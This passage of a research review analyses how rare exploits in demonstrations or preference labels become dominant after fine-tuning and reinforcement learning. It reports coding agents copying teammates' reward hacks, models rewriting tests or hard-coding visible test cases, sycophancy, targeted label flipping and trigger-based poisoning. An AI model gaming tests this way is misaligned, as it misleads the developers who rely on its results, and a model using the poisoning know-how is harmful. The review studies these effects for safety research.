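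Habits also seem to have leaked between situations. About 20% of the recorded play involved sniper rifles, whose users move less and aim differently. Pearce and Zhu tested the agent with an assault rifle, the AK47. Trained on everything, it scored 1.61 kills a minute against computer opponents of medium difficulty. Trained only on play with the AK47 and a similar rifle, 40% of the data, it scored 2.16. An ideal copy would have lost nothing from the extra data, because it would have given the snipers no weight while holding an AK47. (With AK47 play alone the score was 1.68, so the amount of data probably mattered too.)

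Pearce and Zhu mention that cheating is widespread in Counter-Strike, but they did not identify cheaters in their recordings. Their script followed whichever player was doing best on the server, so it would probably have recorded players using illegal aiming software disproportionately often.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on human replays containing known cheaters and then counted how often the model uses their exploits, whether in chess, shooters or speedruns (attempts to finish a game as fast as possible). Chess should be the easiest place to run one, since Lichess identifies accounts that it has suspended. In *How many cheaters do you meet in a year on Lichess?*, a player checked about 730 games from September 2022 to September 2023 and found that Lichess had since suspended 17 of the opponents, or 2.3%. The rate was 1.5% in blitz, a fast form of chess, and 3.2%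 in slower "rapid" games, which leave more time to consult a computer. These figures cover only one player's games and may include people suspended for abuse, and Lichess surely misses some cheaters. Still, Zhang and colleagues used games from an overlapping period, and their description of the data mentions a rating cap but no removal of suspended players.

Researchers who build models of human chess have had little reason to study cheaters. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia models, which used Lichess games from 2016 to 2019, sorted by rating, with 12 million training games for each rating band. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), which modeled particular players, excluded people with unusually high or low win rates and people who played White suspiciously often. These exclusions make sense for modeling normal players, but they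 remove the people whose influence we would want to measure.

Maia-3, a newer model from *Chessformer* (2026), learned from blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Most Lichess players are of middling strength, so its developers resampled the games to represent all skill levels equally. If a skill level accounts for 1% of the games but 10% of the resampled training data, any cheaters at that level count ten times as much as before. These models are usually tested on how often they predict the move the person really played. That test would not expose the problem, because correctly predicting a cheater's move counts as a success.

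Computer-assisted cheating is also awkward to study this way because game records show the moves but not the computer's help. A model trained on them would learn to play a strong move now and then, much as a model trained on pasted chatbot text learns the chatbot's style. Different cheaters' computers will often recommend the same move, so their examples would reinforce each other, and a few cheaters might even have slightly improved the Transcendence models. Throwing games would be a better test because a model could learn to do it from the moves and the result. One of the suspended players in the blog post repeatedly won the opponent's queen with the same trick and then resigned, apparently to look less suspicious.

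### Copying a teammate's cheat

A model can also copy an exploit it sees while working, without any training on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI coding agents problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, where agents could read one another's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

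In one experiment, each agent saw the unlabeled work of six teammates, and a single cheater among the six led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. If the agents had copied their teammates in proportion, about 13 would have cheated, so the honest majority did not outvote the cheater. But these agents were doing more than imitating. They were trying to write a program that passed, every honest program they saw had failed, and they could see from the cheat how to succeed. Many fewer agents copied a cheat when it was labeled "rejected".

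The agents tended to continue once they had begun cheating, as a policy with memory would. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, where no teammate's work was visible, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing the first time. The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, and models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

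The demonstrators here were other AI agents, and the models' weights did not change, so the cheating lasted only while the example remained in the models' context. Vaid leaves open whether including an accepted cheat in a training set would have a lasting effect.

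## When does selecting or rewarding high scores turn a rare exploit into the usual behavior?

A rare exploit becomes common when honest work seldom earns the same score. This can happen whether developers use the score to select demonstrations or to reward the model during reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning can make the exploit much more common. In one experiment, an exploit in about 1% of the demonstrations ended up in 96% of a model's answers. Those demonstrations came from an AI model, and the other evidence comes from calculations and from models trained on synthetic data, so how far these findings apply to human cheaters is partly a guess.

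### Keeping the best demonstrations

Suppose a company has 1,000 demonstrations, of which 30 are exploits with top scores. Of the 970 honest demonstrations, 10% also get top scores. If the company keeps only the top-scoring demonstrations, it keeps 30 exploits and 97 honest ones, so the share of exploits rises from 3% to about 24%.

If selection keeps a fraction a of the exploits and a fraction h of the honest demonstrations, it multiplies the number of exploits per honest demonstration by a/h. Here a is 1 and h is 0.1, so the ratio rises tenfold. A filter that nearly all honest demonstrations pass barely changes the share of exploits.

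Some scores, such as speed or points in a game, have no ceiling, so an exploit may beat every honest attempt. When that happens, if the company keeps the best 50 demonstrations, it gets all 30 exploits and only 20 honest ones, so 60% of the demonstrations it keeps are exploits. If it keeps only the best 30, all of them are exploits.

The ratio a/h also varies from task to task. If no honest programmer fixed a particular bug, filtering for passing tests leaves only exploits as demonstrations for that bug, even if exploits are rare in the dataset as a whole.

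### Rewarding answers that pass

Penalized reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Recall that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If a passing answer earns 1, a failing one earns 0 and the penalty strength β is small, the failing answers all but disappear and the passing ones keep their original proportions. The exploit's final share is then

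e / (e + h)

where e is the starting probability of the exploit and h is now the starting probability of an honest success. If the exploit starts at 1% and honest success at 40%, the exploit ends at 1/41, or about 2.4%. If honest success starts at 0.1%, the exploit ends at 1/1.1, or about 91%. The exploit had the same starting probability and the same reward in both cases. How much it grows depends on how rare honest success is.

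This is the same arithmetic as keeping the top scorers. A perfect copy of the 1,000 demonstrators would exploit 3% of the time and honestly reach the top score 9.7% of the time, so exploits would make up 3/12.7, or the same 24%, of its top-scoring answers. Both results already hold to the nearest percent at β = 0.1. At β = 0.2, the exploit that competes with a 0.1% chance of honest success reaches only 57%, because 38% of answers still fail.

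*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the starting policy always passes or never passes, the best policy under the penalty is the starting policy itself. So if a model already passes every test, 2% of the time by cheating, the best policy still cheats 2% of the time. But if honest work never passes on a task and the model has a 1% chance of cheating, it can learn only to cheat.

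Fully trained models also cheat more when honest success is harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five recent models play Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. The files available to the models included both a hidden copy of the solution and game code with an exploitable bug. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the models learned to do this from demonstrations or from rewards.

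### An exploit in 1% of the demonstrations

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to measure cheating exactly. The model has to combine a few numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The puzzle comes as two Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can fill in the blank, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

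The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses the original numbers correctly. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as an exploit. In the main experiments, the researchers trained on the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only to measure the results.

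The demonstrations came from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which produced about 16,000 traces, each consisting of a summary of its reasoning and the finished files. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 traces that earned the proxy reward, and about 1.2% of these (roughly 190) were exploits. This filter removed no exploits, because every exploit earns the proxy reward. It can hardly have raised their share either, since it discarded only a few hundred traces.

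Khalifa and colleagues used eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem (eight in this case) and training favors those that score above the group's average. When the models went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

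Fine-tuning the models on the traces before reinforcement learning changed the outcome. They still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, so copying alone had not amplified the exploit. But within 100 steps several had begun to cheat regularly, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suspect that differences in the models' earlier training explain the variation, but they did not test this. When they removed the exploits from the traces and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly cheated, so the roughly 190 bad traces seem to have caused the cheating in that model.

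The researchers tested how much the share of exploits matters by fine-tuning three of the smaller models on 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Cheating began later at 5% than at the higher shares. In Llama 3.2 3B, it eventually reached about 80% at all three shares. At 5%, it leveled off at 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares.

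The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 exploits among 15,599 traces, but about 80% of the time after training on 100 among 2,000. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of deliberate poisoning, where roughly the same number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size. They suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration.

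The demonstrations also determined how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after fine-tuning, it rewrote the test nearly every time. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate from 85.0% to 96.3% and left Qwen2.5-3B's at about 60%. By this stage the exploit was Qwen2.5-7B's usual behavior, so a lower temperature made it more frequent.

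The cheating spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, the researchers showed each model up to three tests and hid the rest. Another AI model then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was cheating, and its judgments agreed fairly well with human ones. The share of passing solutions judged to be cheating rose from 4% before this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, the trained models cheated in 10% to 14% of passing solutions. They used a different trick there, writing code that fit only the visible tests. Asked for the largest divisor of a number other than the number itself, one model always returned 1, which is right for the primes 3 and 7 in the visible tests but wrong for most other numbers.

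Much of this should carry over to human demonstrators. The fine-tuning loss doesn't depend on who wrote an answer, and a filter for passing tests would keep a person's exploits as readily as o4-mini's. But o4-mini's exploits were probably much alike, since the models that learned from them nearly always cheated in the same way. People may use a wider range of tricks, each of them rarer. Also, o4-mini wrote down why it was cheating, and those explanations directly connect being stuck with rewriting the test. Recordings of people at work seldom include their reasons. People paid by the task may also cheat on easy problems. Finally, o4-mini wrote both the honest traces and the cheating ones. If human exploiters have a recognizable style, a model might connect cheating with that style instead of with the task in general.

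### Why the exploit displaced honest solutions

The formula e/(e + h) does not explain why cheating rose above 96%. For an exploit that started at 1.2% to become that common, honest success would have to start at about 0.05%. Yet Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of puzzles honestly after training on the cleaned traces. In the contaminated run, its true reward fell during training, so it must have been solving puzzles honestly before it started cheating.

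The likely reason is that the formula assumes too much about what the model can learn. To keep only the honest answers that pass, the model would have to become good enough at the puzzle to know which expression equals 57 before writing it. Suppose instead that it can't improve and can only choose between trying honestly and cheating. The formula then applies to these two strategies, using the average reward for each. If honest attempts pass about 40% of the time and the exploit always passes, the gap in reward is about 0.6, and the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.6/β). The table shows the results for an exploit that starts at 1%, with β at 0.1.

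| Honest success at the start | Final exploit rate if the model can learn which honest answers pass | Final exploit rate if honest success cannot improve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99.5% |

With a weaker penalty, the last column gets worse. Researchers often set β to 0.001. At face value, that setting would eventually make the exploit the usual behavior even where honest success is 90%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves more generally that no fixed penalty can preserve several strategies if one has a large enough reward advantage. Real training runs stop well before they reach the best policy, which may be why some exploits never become usual.

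The timing in Countdown-Code fits this explanation for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where cheating increased sharply when the true reward stopped rising. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B the true reward fell, so cheating was replacing honest solutions those models could already find.

GRPO may make a rare exploit common because it reinforces rare successes most. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight passes, it scores 2.65. If seven pass, each scores 0.38. An exploit that is the only success on a hard puzzle therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as one on an easy puzzle where six honest answers also passed. What the model learns on the hard puzzle then carries over to the easy one, because a test that accepts anything works on every puzzle, while an expression that equals 57 only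 works for that target. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this kind of carryover between problems and finds that it can suppress exploits as well as amplify them.

Whichever answer is already more common also has an advantage. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified policy that chooses among a few outcomes. If outcomes i and j have probabilities p_i and p_j, and both earn the same amount A more than the average, then without a penalty

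d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = A (p_i − p_j)

The left side is the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio of i to j grows. It is positive whenever i is more common than j, so the ratio shifts further toward the more common outcome even though both earn the same reward. If we follow this equation until 99% of answers pass, an exploit that starts at 1% when honest success starts at 40% shrinks to 0.2%, instead of growing to 2.4%. If honest success starts at 0.1%, the same exploit grows to 99%.

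This calculation treats honest success as a single outcome. If the 40% consists of 40 unrelated repairs with a probability of 1% each, the exploit starts out as likely as each of them, and chance determines which becomes the most likely. An exploit that works the same way everywhere has an advantage here, as it does in a plurality vote.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested what happens when exploits and correct answers start out equally common. They asked a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint was an exploit. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% failures, then trained it with GRPO. Afterwards, 99.4% of its answers passed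 but only 2.2% were correct, compared with the half that would have been correct if the two kinds of passing answer had stayed equally common. This is presumably because copying a hint is easier than applying the rules.

In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the exploit's initial share of the passing answers. When it started at 10%, training made correct answers more common. At 30%, correct answers became more common at first, then less common, and at 50% they declined from the start. A developer who checked the 30% run early would have seen both the reward and the true success rate rising.

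The starting rate of an exploit is not enough to predict when it will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) compared 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of the answers were exploits. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. Runs reached it sooner when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few correct answers were left to compete with the exploit. Runs also reached it sooner when the model wrote more answers per problem. An exploit has to appear before training can reward it, and one with a probability of 0.1% per answer has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once among 16 answers and a 6.2% chance among 64.

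### One pattern for everything, or one for each kind of problem

Reinforcement learning can make a minority pattern dominant even when the data contains no cheating. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical data. The worked solutions, all written by AI models, came in three formats, two using computer code and one using ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for right answers to grade-school problems. The models quickly settled on a single format, often during their first pass through the problems.

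Sometimes a format that was less common at the start became dominant. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other, but ended up using the second almost exclusively. The most accurate format usually became dominant. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of data in the first format, the model came to favor that format, even though its starting shares were similar and its answers in the other format had been more accurate. The resulting model was less accurate than the earlier one. A model with a billion parameters settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some variety in the one comparison described in detail, though one format still dominated.

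A format used in 28% of the answers is much more common than most exploits, and none of these formats was dishonest. Still, the results show that training can replace a pattern that most of the starting answers follow, and that it can settle on a worse pattern than another it could have reached.

Demonstrations seem able to introduce an exploit, and rewards seem to make it more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each many attempts at every problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but those without it solved more problems when given enough attempts. On one set of mathematical problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more with 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after. The paper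 concludes that reinforcement learning made solutions the model could already produce more likely, while learning from a stronger teacher's answers could add new ones. Similarly, in Countdown-Code, the traces gave most of the models an exploit they would not otherwise have used, and the reward then made it common. The two models that learned to cheat without traces presumably already had some tendency to do so.

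In *Echo Chamber*, the model ended up using the same format for every problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where the model instead matched its strategy to the problem. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. In half of them, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In the other half, it had to find the starting number from the result. It could work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backward, which suits the second.

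The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,048 solutions, choosing one of the two methods at random for each problem. Afterwards it solved about 80% of problems, picking the wrong method about half the time. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised its success rate to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method to use for each problem. Models that had seen only one method leveled off at 50% to 60% on the longer problems, and none of the models invented a new method.

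Krishnamurthy and colleagues then changed the mix of problems used in reinforcement learning. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, the trained model reasoned forward in about the same percentage of its answers. The model was choosing whichever method suited each problem, although the overall rate alone would make it look as if training had amplified forward reasoning.

This would also explain why some exploits take over completely and others spread only partway. Rewriting the test worked on every Countdown puzzle, while honest attempts sometimes failed, so the exploit was the better strategy for every puzzle as measured by the proxy reward. Other exploits may score better only on hard problems. If honest repairs nearly always pass on 90% of a company's bugs and nearly always fail on the other 10%, a model that selects strategies this well would end up cheating on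 about 10% of bugs, whether 1% or 5% of the demonstrators had cheated.

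## How much influence does a minority of labelers have on a learned reward?

A few labelers who reward an exploit can make a model use it more often if the other labelers can't tell the exploit from honest work. If the others notice it even occasionally, they can outvote a small minority. Both results follow mathematically from fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices. The relevant experiments mostly used labels that researchers deliberately altered, and none used labels from people known to be dishonest.

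### Five percent against a crowd that guesses

Suppose labelers compare honest bug fixes with edited tests. Exploiters supply 5% of the judgments and always prefer the edited test. The other 95% come from honest labelers who see only that both versions pass, so they choose at random. The exploit then wins

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5%

of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.525 / 0.475), or about 0.10.

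Reinforcement learning can magnify even a small reward gap in an exploit's favor, such as 0.1. Under the usual KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the exploit's odds against honest fixes by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.1, the odds grow 2.7 times, so an exploit that starts at 1% of answers rises to about 2.7%. With the same labels but β at 0.02, the odds grow about 149 times, and the exploit rises to about 60%.

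If the honest labelers recognize the edited test and reject it 90% of the time, the exploit wins only 14.5% of comparisons, and the gap is about −1.8. With β at 0.1, training divides the exploit's odds by about 50 million.

To find the break-even point, let m be the exploiters' share of the judgments and q the probability that anyone else chooses the exploit. The exploit wins more than half of the comparisons if

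m + (1 − m) q > 1/2, or q > (1/2 − m) / (1 − m)

With m at 5%, the exploit comes out ahead once the others choose it more than about 47.4% of the time.

The condition becomes simpler if we separate noticing from guessing. Say the honest labelers notice the exploit in a fraction v of comparisons, always reject it when they do, and otherwise toss a coin. Then q is (1 − v)/2, and the condition reduces to

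m > (1 − m) v

Honest labelers who miss the exploit choose at random, so their judgments cancel out. The learned reward therefore favors the exploit if exploiters supply more judgments than the honest labelers who notice it. If exploiters are 5% of labelers, the honest labelers need to notice the exploit in only about one comparison in 19 to outweigh them.

The table shows how common an exploit becomes if it starts at 1% and β is 0.1. Rejecting the exploit 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, corresponds to noticing it in 80% of comparisons.

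| Exploiters' share of judgments | Others never notice | Others notice 20% of the time | Others notice 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.06% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 37% | 2.2% | under 0.001% |

Whether the majority can see an exploit generally matters more than how many labelers reward it. Near the break-even point, an extra percentage point of exploiters has about as large an effect as an extra percentage point in the chance that other labelers notice the exploit. But exploiters are usually a few percent of the labelers at most, while the chance of noticing can be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. The size of the minority does matter when nobody else can see the exploit.

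An exploit may not need a dishonest minority at all. If honest labelers choose the edited test 55% of the time because the change looks tidier, the exploit rises from 1% to 7% at the same β, which is more than the 5% minority achieved. (Gameable users can supply this sort of approval.)

### How reliable is the honest majority?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 Prolific workers each make 20 ordinary comparisons between two AI answers. In four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Workers did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer.

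The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. If honest labelers rejected an exploit at that rate, a minority of about 11% could cancel them out. The workers are probably more accurate than 56%, because the existing labels contain errors too. Two people who each recognize the better answer 67% of the time, and err independently, also agree on about 56% of pairs. If honest labelers rejected the exploit 67% of the time, the minority would have to reach about 26% to cancel them out.

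This study did not include answers designed to fool the workers. A disguised exploit would presumably be harder to reject than an ordinary bad answer, so a smaller minority would be enough to promote it.

### Obvious and disguised versions of an exploit

This section has so far assumed that every edited test looks equally good to labelers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens when labelers like some versions of a bad behavior more than others. The paper studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the same mathematics applies to an exploit.

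For every pair of one sycophantic and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that labelers prefer the sycophantic one. They then average these log-odds over the pairs, giving more weight to answers that the starting policy is more likely to write. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers exactly and the penalty is strong, training increases sycophancy when the average is positive and reduces it when the average is negative.

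A weaker penalty can make an exploit more common even when a very strong penalty would make it rarer. Suppose 90% of a model's edited tests are well disguised, and labelers choose these over an honest fix 55% of the time. The other 10% are clumsy, and labelers choose them only 5% of the time. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so under a very strong penalty the exploit becomes slightly rarer. But with β at 0.1, the labelers' rejections lead training to eliminate the clumsy edits, while the odds of the disguised ones are multiplied by 7.4. An exploit that starts at 1% ends at 6.3%.

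Shapira and colleagues also measured public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers rose, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This supports the prediction about direction, but many labelers probably prefer agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small minority contributed.

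### When only exploiters judge the exploit

Exploiters' share of the whole dataset can differ greatly from their share of the comparisons that involve the exploit. If they label all of those comparisons and always prefer the edited test, no finite reward gap fits the data perfectly, so the fitted gap keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the end of training. At a β of 0.1, even a gap of 1 would raise the exploit from 1% of answers to more than 99%.

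This could happen if labelers choose their own tasks, or if few people have the expertise for a task and one of them is dishonest. It could also happen when users rate answers to their own questions, since a person who wants the exploit is more likely to ask questions that elicit it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief will often prefer responses that confirm it.

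A button for skipping difficult comparisons might also give exploiters more weight, by removing random guesses that would dilute their consistent votes. In the opening example, suppose honest labelers who can't see a difference skip 90% of the comparisons instead of guessing. The exploiters skip none, so their share of the remaining judgments rises from 5% to 34%. The exploit now wins 67% of the comparisons, the reward gap is 0.72, and with β at 0.1 the exploit rises from 1% to 93%.

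### Pooled rewards follow the Borda count

With only two answers to rank, the pooled reward follows the majority, but with three or more it can go against the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. An and Du (2026) also treat preference training as an implicit Borda count in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting methods in machine learning.

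The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model free to give every answer any score. Without any extra penalty on the scores, the best fit then has

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c)

for every answer a, where the sums run over all the other answers c. The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the real ones. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rates, so an answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score.

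Here is an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in one of their proofs, written out as an election among three answers.

| Share of labelers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Answer A beats each of answers B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C 90% of the time, so its average win rate is 65%. C averages 25%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest reward, although 60% of labelers think A is the best answer.

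An exploit can earn a higher learned reward if it is often compared with very bad answers. For example, an edited test passes, so it may beat failed repairs more reliably than a long, confusing honest fix does. Those wins raise the exploit's reward even if most labelers prefer the honest fix when comparing the two directly.

The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose 52% of labelers prefer A to B, 48% prefer B to A, and everyone prefers both to C. A's average win rate is 76% and B's is 74%. If some of B's supporters, who provide 5% of the judgments, falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 73.5%. B then has the higher reward, because A led by only two points. Checking only the comparison between A and B would not expose these labelers, since they reported that preference truthfully.

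In an experiment with language models, researchers pooled labels from two sets of instructions, half favoring the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels, so the results are partly evidence about AI judges. The researchers tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on the pooled labels preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. Labelers who judge only helpfulness resemble honest labelers who can't see an exploit, but here they supplied half of the labels rather than a minority.

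### Random errors and errors that point one way

Labelers who make random mistakes do much less damage than labelers who all favor the same thing. If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, an answer's win rate changes from P to

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2)

Flipping labels moves the win rate toward 50%, but can't move it past 50% unless more than half of the labels are flipped. With 20% flipped, a 90% win rate becomes 74%, and the reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but because the gap is roughly halved, training on this reward has roughly the same effect as doubling β.

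Experiments mostly agree that reward models can tolerate a minority of wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models stayed about as accurate until 30% to 40% of the labels had been flipped, although they became less confident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.804 on a standard test after training on labels with 25% random noise. It scored 0.757 with 50% noise and 0.532 with entirely random labels, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

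Wu measured both the reward gap and accuracy, using a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap in a model with 86 million parameters, but it took 33% to halve the gap in a model with 2 billion parameters. The formula predicts that flipping about 20% to 25% would halve the gap, depending on the original win rates. In the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

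However, accuracy on clean comparisons may be a poor guide to the quality of a trained model's answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also flipped labels at random, and the two training methods with the highest accuracy produced the answers that won least often.

In *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons after reversing between 0.5% and 5% of the labels. They chose which labels to reverse either at random or with a tool that reads a model's internal activity to find the comparisons that taught the most about safety. The table gives the reward models' scores on a safety test, out of 100.

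| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% flipped at random | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5% chosen and flipped | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5% chosen and flipped | 71.8 | 75.1 |

About 500 chosen flips therefore did much more damage to safety than 5,000 random ones. The random flips at 5% did lower the scores for ordinary conversation, from about 89 to 84, while the chosen flips left those scores about the same or slightly higher.

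Wu also found that it matters which labels are flipped, but the most damaging flips were different from those Shi and colleagues found. Flipping the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, the small-gap flips reversed 40% of the model's preferences on test comparisons, and the large-gap flips reversed 23%. The results may differ because Wu measured the overall signal in a mixed dataset, while Shi and colleagues measured one trait, which may depend on relatively few comparisons.

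Exploiters' false labels probably resemble the chosen flips in *SAFER* more than random flips, because they concern one kind of behavior and all point the same way. But exploiters don't know which comparisons will affect a model most, so the same number of false labels from them should usually do less damage than the chosen flips.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but not of a consistent minority. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained models on 300,000 comparisons in which noise had changed a third of the labels. The relationship it was testing still held, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that extra comparisons let the noise average out. But in the opening example, extra comparisons would make the exploit more likely to win a majority. With an expected win rate of 52.5%, the exploit has about a 27% chance of losing most of 100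 comparisons by luck, and almost no chance of losing most of 10,000.

### Does the number or the share matter?

The pooled reward depends on the exploiters' share of the relevant comparisons. Let e be the number of judgments from exploiters, h the number in which honest labelers notice and reject the exploit, and g the number of honest guesses. The reward gap is then about

ln[(e + g/2) / (h + g/2)]

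Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons involving edited tests, of which 50 come from exploiters and 950 are guesses. Adding 100,000 comparisons of poems greatly reduces the exploiters' share of the whole dataset but doesn't change the comparisons involving edited tests. Adding 100 comparisons in which honest labelers catch the edited test changes the outcome, because these outnumber the exploiters' 50. A real reward model generalizes between topics, so the poems might have some effect, but they don't directly contradict the exploiters.

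Some experiments find that the number of bad examples matters, and others find that the share does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave badly only when a hidden trigger appeared. About 250 bad documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. The clean text never included the trigger, so it never showed the model a different way to respond to it, which may explain why the share mattered so little. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the behavior in one of their experiments. The bad examples were documents and written answers, however, and preference labels might work differently.

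Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user's feedback can change a model for everyone, although most open-ended answers changed much less. The number of bad judgments mattered more than their share.

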